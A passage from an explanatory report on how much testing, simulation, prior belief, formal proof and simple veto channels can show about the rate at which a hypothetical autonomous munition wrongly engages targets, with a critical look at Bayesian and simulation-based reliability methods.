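| Claim: p is below | Believed value, ε | Rule of three, 95% | CBI, θ = 50% | CBI, θ = 90% | Confidence after 300 trials, θ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 299 | 326 | 83 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2,995 | 3,270 | 830 | 57% |
| one in a million | one in ten million | about 3 million | about 3.3 million | about 830,000 | 50.007% |

CBI is useful for the 1% claim. The existing 300 trials are almost enough for an evaluator with 50% prior confidence, and an evaluator with 90% prior confidence would have needed only 83.

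For the one-in-a-million claim, the same 300 trials multiply the odds by 1.0003, so they would bring an evaluator to 95% confidence only if she were already 94.999% confident. Starting at 90% cuts the requirement from 3 million trials to 830,000, or from about 820 years to 227 at ten live engagements a day. Even if she were 90% confident that the munition never errs, she would need about 747,000 trials.

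Conservative Bayesian inference requires more trials than the rule of three when the evaluator's prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε is below about 56%. At 10%, it requires 5.7 million trials. The requirement also grows as ε approaches b. If ε is one in two million, the earlier figure of 830,000 trials rises to about 1.5 million. No number of trials can support a bound below ε, because the worst-case prior puts no probability there.

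### The driverless-car studies

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to the question that Kalra and Paddock had asked for RAND. They supposed that a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that evaluators have some prior confidence that it has succeeded. The goal is to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Approach | Miles without a death |
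|---|---|
| RAND, no prior | 275 million |
| CBI, 90% confident that the goal has been met | 69 million |
| CBI, 10% confident that the goal has been met | 476 million |

With the stronger belief, the fleet of 100 cars in the RAND calculation would need to drive for about three years instead of 12.5. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), CBI could reduce road testing to a feasible amount if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high.

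The 90% confidence is demanding because it requires believing that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, if that system doesn't use machine learning and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The munition has such systems for its area and time limits, but not for telling a van from a launcher.

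Extensions of the method cover cars that move to a new city or receive new software, but evidence from the old conditions counts only partially. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), 1,000 failure-free trials in the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones.

### What one failure does

After one failure, the rule of three requires about 60% more testing to support the same limit. The increase can be far larger with CBI. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 1.15 billion miles with the flat prior and 3.88 billion with CBI and the 90% belief.

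The worst prior changes when testers see a failure. It then places the evaluator's probability that the system is good at the lowest failure rate she considers possible. A failure at that rate would be extremely unlikely, so seeing one is strong evidence that the system is not good. Zhao and colleagues set that lowest rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for accidents such as a burst tyre.

With the same floor, the evaluator who started at 90% would need about 21 million trials of the munition after one wrongful engagement, compared with 830,000 after none. The 21 million would fall to about 5.4 million if she could argue that no such munition errs less than once in 100 million engagements, so after a failure, evidence that the munition cannot be extremely reliable reduces the number of trials the manufacturer needs.

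Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the type of error can matter when software sorts inputs into two classes. A recogniser, for example, can take a van for a launcher or a launcher for a van. If testers see no errors, the distinction makes no difference to the number of trials. But suppose the evaluator has set a floor only for the two error rates combined, and the recogniser takes one van for a launcher. Her beliefs allow for a good recogniser that only ever makes the opposite mistake, and that recogniser could not have made this one. The worst-case confidence therefore drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

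Confidence can recover if the log records only that an error occurred, not its type. The less detailed record therefore leads to the more optimistic claim, even though the evaluator has used it as cautiously as she can. Salako and Muhammad show that confidence can also recover with the full record if the evaluator sets a separate floor for each type of error. A munition's test log should therefore record the type of every error, and the evaluator should set the floors before she reads it.

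### When trials are not independent

The calculations so far assume that one trial's result does not affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the evaluator be unsure of this assumption. Besides p, their model uses s, the chance that a trial fails if the previous trial failed. Trials are independent when s equals p, and both failures and successes cluster when s is higher.

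In the extreme case, s is 1 and every trial repeats the first result. A munition with a p of 1% then has a 99% chance of passing every trial, whether there are 300 or three million, so the whole test gives no more evidence than a single trial. Testing without the jamming that triggers a fault, or always against the same four vehicles, comes close to this.

Suppose the evaluator who was initially 90% confident in the one-in-a-million claim also thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are dependent in this way. The worst-case prior assigns that 5% to a munition whose p is just above the limit and whose tests are fully dependent.

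| Failure-free trials | Confidence if the trials are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% |
| 830,000 | 95% | 92% |
| 2.2 million | 98.5% | 93% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 30 million | over 99.9% | 47% |

With this doubt included, confidence peaks at about 93% and then falls, because after 30 million trials even a munition that errs once in ten million engagements would very probably have failed at least once. A worse munition would still have a perfect record if the test could not expose its errors. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with three priors, and proved that confidence in their model tends to zero whenever the evaluator allows any chance of this clustering.

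Doubt about whether the trials are independent matters for modest claims too. If we start with 90% confidence that p is no higher than 0.1%, the munition's 300 trials give 99% confidence that p is below 1% when the trials are certain to be independent, but 93% when there is a 5% chance that they are not.

Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the model to evaluators with less detailed beliefs and to tests with failures. If the evaluator is 90% sure that the system has no faults, her confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 5% doubt that the tests are independent, it cannot exceed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or 94.7%, so she would never reach 95%.

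A few isolated failures can eventually leave the evaluator more confident than a perfect record would. A failure followed by a success rules out the possibility that every trial simply repeats the first result, which had been lowering her confidence. Each further failure still greatly increases the testing required.

An evaluator can do better than wait for a failure by checking that the observers catch errors planted on purpose and by varying the vehicles, weather and jamming between trials. Salako and Zhao consider the evaluator responsible for ruling out missed errors and overly similar trials when the conservative result casts doubt on a perfect record. Their model links each trial only to the one before and cannot represent a munition that fails only in winter.

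### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One objection to CBI is that nobody holds the beliefs it calculates with. No engineer thinks that a munition's p must be either exactly one in ten million or just above one in a million. Salako and Muhammad replied in 2025 that the worst prior represents an opinion that the evaluator's evidence has failed to exclude, rather than the evaluator's own. If she finds part of it absurd, she can add a belief that rules that part out.

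Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of trials needed, but it also shows where the evidence is missing. Suppose the evaluator thinks the munition is probably either excellent or plainly bad. She gives a 50% chance to a p below one in ten million, a 40% chance to a p above 0.1%, and only 10% to everything between. After 300 failure-free trials, her worst-case confidence in the one-in-a-million claim rises from 50% to 56%, and after 3,000 it reaches 81%. Several thousand more would raise it only to about 83%, because the remaining 10% could belong to a munition slightly worse than the claim, which would take millions of trials to detect. To reach 95% without that many trials, she would have to know in advance that the munition isn't slightly worse than the manufacturer says.

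The opposite objection is that a method that can require only a quarter of the usual miles is hardly conservative. CBI makes worst-case assumptions about whatever the evaluator leaves unspecified, but it accepts her prior confidence, θ, as given, an input the rule of three does not use. If she enters 90% when her evidence justifies only 50%, then after 830,000 trials she will report 95% confidence instead of the correct 68%.

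Zhao and colleagues warned in 2020 that the worst prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. Suppose an evaluator gives the munition a 50% chance of having a failure probability p below one in ten million. The prior that gives the highest average failure probability after 300 failure-free trials puts the other 50% at a p of about 0.4%. If she then used that prior to judge the claim that p is below one in a million, she would report 78% confidence instead of the 50.007% given by the worst prior for that claim, because 300 trials would probably reveal a p of 0.4%.

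These objections concern the justification for θ rather than the mathematics. Bishop and colleagues observe that it is hard to get experts to state even one or two points of their beliefs as probabilities, and that people judge extreme probabilities very poorly. Test results on parts, simulations and the developer's record might all support a value of θ, but Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that supporting beliefs strong enough for the dependability now expected of driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem". In 2025 Salako and Muhammad still listed the best way to elicit such beliefs as an open question. They added that, for ultra-high reliability, CBI will need prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

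## What evidence could justify a strong prior belief about a weapon's autonomy?

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a belief that the evaluator held before the trials, which needs justification. The most useful belief would be that the weapon, or some part of it, will never fail. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines "perfection" as never failing in a specific operating environment. For the invented munition, perfection would mean that p is exactly zero in the conditions of the campaign. Nobody can be certain of that, so the evaluator states a probability of perfection.

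### What 300 trials add to a belief in perfection

Suppose she gives the munition a 90% probability of perfection and won't say how unreliable it would be otherwise. Call its failure probability in that case q. After n failure-free trials, the chance of m more is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

Salako and Muhammad use the prior that makes the chance of a clean campaign as low as possible. With 300 trials and a campaign of 10,000 engagements, the worst q is about one in 2,700. A munition with that q would still pass all 300 trials nine times out of ten, and would then average about four wrongful engagements in the campaign. Passing all 300 live trials therefore raises the chance of a clean campaign only from 90% to 91%.

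| Prior belief in perfection | Chance of a clean campaign, no trials | After 300 failure-free trials | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

With a flat prior, the same 300 trials gave a 3% chance of a campaign without failures. The entire difference between 3% and 91% comes from the prior belief in the weapon's perfection.

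Trials can strengthen the belief that a munition is perfect only if the evaluator is willing to say how often an imperfect one would err. If she starts out 90% confident of perfection and is sure that an imperfect munition would err at least once in 100 engagements, 300 trials without an error raise her confidence to 99.5%. If an imperfect munition might err only once in 1,000 engagements, the same trials raise her confidence to 92%. If it might err only once in a million, her confidence stays at about 90%. A single wrongful engagement reduces her confidence in perfection to zero.

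### Development process, track record and component tests

A manufacturer can cite how carefully it built the munition as evidence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) accept in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some practices remove whole classes of fault, but they write that engineers usually know little about how much a practice improves reliability on average, and generally nothing about how much it improved a particular system. An auditor who confirms that the developers followed their process may still have no way to turn that finding into a value of θ.

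The two are more hopeful about very simple or very thoroughly analysed software. They think one could credibly put the probability that such a program is imperfect between one in 100 and one in 10,000, though they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. The munition's recogniser is neither simple nor open to that kind of analysis.

The record of earlier weapons supports a less optimistic prior. Half of the 52 major American systems in the National Research Council's count missed their reliability thresholds. An evaluator who knew nothing else about a new weapon might therefore give it an even chance of meeting an ordinary reliability requirement, and a lower chance of meeting a one-in-a-million failure limit. Anyone can check this figure, but it covers every kind of breakdown, and no comparable count exists for wrongful engagements by weapons that choose their own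 targets.

A manufacturer would probably prefer to cite its own older munition. If that munition had completed 2,000 engagements without a known error, the rule of three would put its p below 0.15%. That figure doesn't automatically apply to a new model. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing safety-related software, explains that "proven in use" arguments rest on the same strict assumptions as failure-free tests. Engineers can't relax these assumptions slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because there are many points at which a tiny change in input switches the software's behaviour.

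Component tests are the easiest evidence for an outsider to repeat, and they can justify considerable confidence in a small program. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Such tests do not help justify the belief that made conservative inference attractive, 90% confidence that p is below one in ten million. Reaching that confidence by testing the recogniser, starting from a flat prior, would take about 23 million failure-free trials, roughly ten times as many trials as the belief saves.

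### How far to trust the experts

The remaining source of evidence is the judgement of people who know the system well. An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims she calls 90% likely turn out to be true.

Engineers have sometimes done badly by this measure. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven leading geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each also gave a range he thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven ranges would miss less than 1% of the time. But they were all judging the same embankment and may have shared a mistaken assumption.

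Richard Feynman found a wider spread when he investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. Estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles flew 135 missions in total, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

The Joint Chiefs' "negligible factor" and the armies' dud rates for the M85 bomblet look like the same kind of error. People remember these cases because the experts were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often weapons experts are wrong in general.

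Checking whether an expert's confidence is justified would require the same arithmetic as testing the munition. To show with 95% confidence that an expert's "99% sure" claims are wrong less than 1% of the time, somebody would have to check 299 of them and find every one correct. Claims that a failure probability is one in a million can't be included in this count, because nobody ever learns the true value.

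### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input, and a computer can check each step. Until recently, proving real software correct took specialists years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

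Software checks the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), so nobody has to read them. This is an advantage over every other kind of evidence discussed here, because a buyer can rerun the checker without trusting the seller.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 places where automated tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and do not show that the programs compute the right answer.

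Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* shows how analysis could support a claim that a simple program never misses a deadline. This approach would suit a munition's boundary check and abort routine, but it assumes that the deadline is right. If the engineers allowed the abort routine two seconds and the munition hits a van after one, the routine can meet its deadline and still fail to prevent the strike.

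In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about AI-written proofs in general, arguing that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but the abort example supports it.

### Proofs about neural networks

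Researchers have also proved properties of learned recognisers, and they compare their proof tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. In a typical task, the tool has to prove that no small change to the pixels of one correctly classified image alters the network's answer.

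Researchers trained the networks in the table specifically to make such proofs easier. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. "Certified" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool completed a proof.

| Images | Largest change to each pixel, share of full brightness | Classified correctly | Certified |
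|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 0.8% | 85% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.4% | 41% | 28% |

The wider network classifies more images correctly, but the tool certifies fewer images for it, partly because it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14% of them. One task in the competition involves detecting objects in a scene, which is closer to what a munition does, but it uses a cut-down network and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

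Changes that matter in flight are much larger. In another task, the tools verify a classifier against camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

Proof can establish more when a network has only a few inputs with a clear meaning. The competition includes a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state a rule for a whole range of situations and try to prove that the network follows it. The small image detector takes about 8,100 numbers, and nobody can write such a rule for images of vans.

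The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They want future entrants to produce proofs that others can check, which would give neural networks the same advantage as the library proofs.

This evidence supports claims such as "this photograph of a van will still be classified as a van if slight noise is added". It does not support any value of θ for the campaign, because the munition will encounter vans that are not in any test set.

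### A simple check around a complex component

Since strong evidence is available only for simple programs, an engineer might give a simple program the power to stop a complex one. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much confidence this arrangement justifies. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it could plausibly be fault-free. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler.

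Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Multiplying their failure probabilities would be wrong, for the same reason as with programs that vote. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply two different kinds of quantity. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Then:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. So the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
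2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about the program and does not vary from one demand to the next. If pA and pB are known, learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing about whether A will fail this time.
4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most pA × pB.

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test, she may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements and start to doubt B as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, also expect the two beliefs to be dependent. Littlewood and Rushby account for this dependence with a probability C that some shared cause defeats both channels, which makes the bound C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

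| Shared cause, C | A fails, pA | B is imperfect, pB | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 100,000 | one in 1,000 | one in 100 | 2 in 100,000 |
| one in 100,000 | one in 1,000 | one in 1,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| one in 100,000 | one in 10,000 | one in 10,000 | 1.001 in 100,000 |

In the first row, testers can show the figure for A with about 3,000 failure-free trials, whereas testing the complete system to that row's bound would take about 150,000. In the last row, C accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Littlewood and Rushby chose the value for C because British nuclear guidance recommends it as the lowest figure to claim for shared causes. They leave open whether it is too cautious for systems that need ultra-high reliability.

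### A veto on places

For a weapon, channel B would most naturally be a veto. The recogniser chooses a target, and a small separate program blocks the attack if the target is outside the permitted area or is on a list of protected sites such as hospitals. An unnecessary veto is no worse for the army than a dud. It would be more serious in a ship's missile defence, where it could let a missile through.

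Suppose that without a veto the munition's p is 0.1%, so the campaign averages 10 wrongful engagements, and that a fifth of these strike something outside the area or at a listed site. Suppose also that the veto has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, and that causes that defeat both the recogniser and the veto add one attack per 100,000 engagements.

| What the munition wrongly attacks | Average in the campaign, no veto | With the veto |
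|---|---|---|
| Something outside the area or at a listed site | 2 | 0.12 |
| Anything else inside the area | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 8.1 |

The veto removes 94% of the first kind and none of the second, so even a perfect veto would only bring the total down to 8. The veto cannot recognise an ice-cream van parked where a launcher might be, an ambulance on the road, or a warehouse where families took shelter after somebody compiled the list.

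Even the 0.12 depends on the veto receiving the weapon's correct position. If false satellite signals cause half of the attacks outside the area, and the veto relies on the same signals, the figure rises to about 1.1. The program could still be perfect in the sense that it always compares the reported position with the map correctly.

Two airliner incidents that Littlewood and Rushby discuss show how a working monitor can fail to help or even make things worse. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe because fuel was not reaching their tanks. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them still counted as working. In 1997 a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a data fault. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast,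 so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays during the recovery.

A buyer of the munition would want to know who drew the map, how old the list of sites is, and what the veto does when its sensors disagree. An outsider can check these things far more easily than they can check the recogniser.

### Who supplies the prior?

The manufacturer knows the most about the munition and gains the most from a high prior. In the earlier example of a claim that p is below 1%, raising prior confidence from 50% to 90% cut the failure-free trials needed from 326 to 83. At the pace of StormBreaker's operational test, the extra 243 trials would take four years. The armed service may set an equally high prior if it wants the weapon for a war already under way.

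An engineer who has spent years improving a recogniser may sincerely believe that it is excellent, and 300 trials without a failure would give her no reason to doubt it. A single failure would, so it matters who scores the trials. A manufacturer relying on a 90% belief that its weapon is perfect has a strong incentive to argue that a wrongful engagement was a "no test" caused by somebody else's equipment. Sometimes that will be true, as it was for the two StormBreaker failures that DOT&E excluded, but in that case an independent office made the decision.

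A weapons regulator could cap the prior belief θ, as Britain limits what anyone may claim for a nuclear system. The cap could be 50%, for example, for any learned recogniser whose developer is the only source of the evidence. It would be crude, and it would raise the number of trials needed to support the one-in-a-million claim back above three million.

Independent assessors, in a role like that of the Drell panel's red teams, could also set the prior themselves and record their reasons before the first trial. They would need to understand the software, and the Pentagon's test office has lost most of its civilian staff.

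A buyer might also ask the manufacturer to back its belief with money. A firm that is 90% sure its weapon will get through a campaign without a wrongful engagement should be willing to accept a contract with a $1 million bonus if it does and a $9 million penalty if it doesn't, since by its own estimate it would break even. A firm that privately thinks the chance is 50% would expect to lose $4 million. Someone other than the firm and the army would have to count the wrongful engagements, and in a war zone there may be nobody else who can reach the wreckage and find out what the munition was supposed to hit.

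## Can millions of simulated engagements make up for few live trials?

A manufacturer that cannot justify a strong prior can still add trials by simulating them. Suppose the maker of the invented munition simulates 10 million engagements and finds no wrongful ones. The rule of three then puts the simulated munition's failure rate below 0.3 in a million, which meets the claim of one in a million. But this bound applies only to the simulated munition, and the army will use the real one.

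### The simulation gap

Imagine that every live engagement has a matched simulation, with the same vehicles, weather, light and flight path. When a live engagement is wrongful, its matched simulation is either wrongful too or clean. The two are wrongful together no more often than the simulator's own failure rate, s. The chance that the live engagement is wrongful while the simulation is clean is the simulation gap, g. Therefore

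p ≤ s + g

The 10 million simulated engagements limit s, but only live engagements with a matched simulation provide information about g. If the manufacturer rebuilds all 300 live engagements in the simulator and every one is clean in both, it has found no disagreements in 300 comparisons, which limits g to about 1%.

| Evidence | What it limits | Limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million simulated engagements | Simulated failure rate, s | 0.3 in a million |
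| 300 live engagements with matched simulations | Simulation gap, g | 0.994% |
| Both together | Real failure probability, p | 1.000% |
| The same 300 live engagements alone | Real failure probability, p | 0.994% |

Adding the simulations slightly loosens the limit on p because the evaluator now relies on two limits, either of which might be wrong, and has to divide the 5% chance of error between them.

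A billion more simulated runs would change only s. To support the one-in-a-million claim this way, the manufacturer would have to show that g is below 0.7 in a million, which takes about 4.3 million matched live trials, more than the three million it would need without a simulator. Even if the simulator is that accurate, the 300 matched trials can't show it, because a simulator that misses one wrongful engagement in every 1,000 has a 74% chance of matching the live result in all 300.

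Researchers on driverless cars have studied the gap between simulation and reality most. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure this gap or try to reduce it. They conclude that repeating simulations reduces random error but not errors in the model. They also warn against treating simulated tests as independent evidence when the tests share a modelling error. Of the studies reviewed, 179 try to reduce the gap, but showing that a simulator has improved does not show that the remaining gap is acceptable.

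For a munition, the gap between simulation and reality probably lies mostly in the images. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a learned system can respond differently to synthetic and real inputs that look alike to people. Some simulators avoid this problem by leaving recognition out. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, reports a test in which the researchers gave the driving software the true positions of surrounding objects. That is a sensible way to test how a car plans its route, but giving a munition the correct label for every vehicle would not test whether it can tell a van from a launcher.

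### Making rare failures common

Large numbers of simulations can also take a long time to run. The *TeraSim* test took 936 hours on several 36-core machines to complete about 6,000 drives, and at that pace 10 million would take 178 years. Engineers therefore use rare-event methods, which make failures common in the simulator and then adjust the estimated failure rate to correct for this.

The best-known method is importance sampling. Suppose the simulated munition errs only when it meets a civilian lorry carrying long pipes in fog. Such scenes make up one simulated engagement in 100,000, and the munition errs in 10% of them, so its simulated failure rate is one in a million. A tester who drew scenes at their natural frequency would need about 50 million runs to see 50 failures. If she puts such scenes into half of the runs, 1,000 runs produce about 50 failures. The scenes now appear 50,000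 times too often, so she counts each failure as 1/50,000 of a failure. Dividing the total by 1,000 runs gives one in a million, which is the simulator's true failure rate.

The correction uses the simulator's own frequencies. If pipe lorries are 100 times more common on the real road than in the simulator, the real failure rate is 100 times higher than the estimate, and the calculation cannot show this. The tester also knew which kind of scene to test. If all 1,000 runs had been clean, the 500 ordinary scenes among them would have shown only that the munition errs in fewer than about 0.6% of ordinary scenes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that these estimates are right on average but that it is hard to say how much confidence they deserve when the number of runs is limited. It offers a way to calculate that confidence within the simulator.

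An adaptive search uses the result of each run to choose the next scene, moving towards scenes in which the weapon nearly failed. It is good at finding failures, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that scenes chosen to expose failures don't directly show how often those failures would occur in use.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined the two ideas. They trained the simulated cars around a driverless car to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, when it would be most informative. Such moments are rare, so they discarded the uneventful parts of the training data, 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and trained the neural network on the rest. The driverless car crashed about 20,000 times as often in this more dangerous traffic as in normal traffic.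 After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in normal simulated traffic.

The table shows how many test drives they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
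| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The last two rows seem to contradict the rule of three. Their figures imply a crash rate of around one in a million drives, which Feng and colleagues measured with fewer than 200 drives of a physical car. They needed so few because they provoked crashes and had large collections of driving data showing how often ordinary drivers make each manoeuvre. They call their estimates unbiased, but mean only that the estimates agree on average with their model of normal traffic. The study varied other vehicles' behaviour and the shape of the road, and left weather to future work. Varying only these would not reveal, for example, that the car's camera misses a white lorry against a low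 sun.

An army could apply the same idea to live trials. If fog affected 1% of engagements and caused all of the munition's errors, 300 error-free live engagements in fog would put an upper bound of about 0.01% on p. But the army would also have to show that the munition makes almost no errors in clear weather, and showing that those errors occur in at most 0.01% of engagements takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

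Faster simulations don't help with the gap either. A 2,000-fold speed-up would at best make the manufacturer's 10 million runs equivalent to 20 billion, which would lower the limit on s from 0.3 in a million to 0.15 in a billion. The limits on g and p would both stay at about 1%.

### Using a few live trials to correct many simulated ones

Testers can measure a simulator's inaccuracy and correct for it. Suppose they want to know a munition's average miss distance. They fly it 100 times, simulate the same 100 flights and calculate the average difference, live result minus simulated result. They then simulate thousands of other flights and add that difference to the simulated average. If the simulator tracks reality closely, the difference hardly varies from flight to flight, so 100 flights are enough to estimate it well. Statisticians call this method control variates. Prediction-powered inference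 applies the same correction to estimates from any predictive model, and versions of it give valid confidence limits from small samples.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between live and simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n matched trials and k additional simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × (variance of a single live result)

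With unlimited simulations, testers need only 1 − ρ² times as many live trials for the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and live outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of live trials by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about four-fifths.

In *Sim2Val*, the simulator predicted a driverless car's distance to the nearest vehicle so well that 138 real drives and 781 additional simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. More simulations would have further reduced the number of real drives needed. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real speed errors was only 0.07, and simulation did not reduce the amount of real testing needed until the researchers trained a model to translate one into the other.

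Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up household objects. With 60 matched trials per test, they needed a fifth to a quarter fewer real trials. When they increased the number of extra simulations to 50,000, their best method gained almost nothing after the first 5,000. More simulations could not reduce the uncertainty caused by variation in the differences between real and simulated results in the 60 matched trials.

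| What the testers measured | Correlation, ρ | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Car's distance to the nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 83% |
| Robot arm, software trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm, general-purpose software, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same arm and software, without the hardest position | about −0.05 | none |
| Four-legged robot's speed error, before translation | 0.07 | none |

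A later method, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), does not need matched pairs. It trains a neural network on simulations, older software versions and related robots to predict real results. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, enough to give 300 real trials the precision of nearly 500.

### Why the correlation is missing when it matters

None of these savings applies to a munition that has never made a wrongful engagement. A correlation measures how closely two results vary together. If all 300 live engagements are free of wrongful engagements, the live result never varies, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero.

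The fourth row of the table shows an example of this. When Badithela and colleagues left out the starting position where the arm failed most often, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about zero, although the arm and the simulator had not changed. The remaining trials were mostly successes, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between them. A weapon good enough to field would also succeed in most of its trials, leaving only small differences for a simulator to predict.

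Even if somebody could supply ρ, it would have to be extraordinarily high. For rare failures that occur equally often in both settings, ρ is roughly the share of real failures that also happen in the simulator. Applying the variance formula to the three million trials behind a one-in-a-million claim gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| Share of real failures also seen in simulation | Live trials still needed |
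|---|---|
| 50% | about 2.3 million |
| 90% | about 570,000 |
| 99% | about 60,000 |
| 99.995% | about 300 |

Three hundred live trials would be enough only if the simulator missed no more than one real failure in 20,000. Testers would have to collect tens of thousands of real failures to check that.

A tester might measure something that varies in every trial, such as the match score that the recogniser gives each van, instead of counting failures. The 300 live trials could then show that real and simulated scores agree closely. But suppose glare from a wet road sends a van's score above the attack threshold in one scene in 10,000, and the simulator does not model glare. The 300 trials would have a 97% chance of including no such scene, and the measured correlation would then look excellent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val* that their method covers average performance and leaves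 rare, severe outcomes to other tests.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, designed a method that stays valid no matter how bad the simulators are. It tests each possible value of a robot's performance by betting against it. Simulator results help set the size of each bet, but only real trials determine its outcome. The method rejects a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 20, which gives 95% confidence. In tests on several robots and on synthetic data, its confidence intervals were on average about half as wide as those of competing methods.

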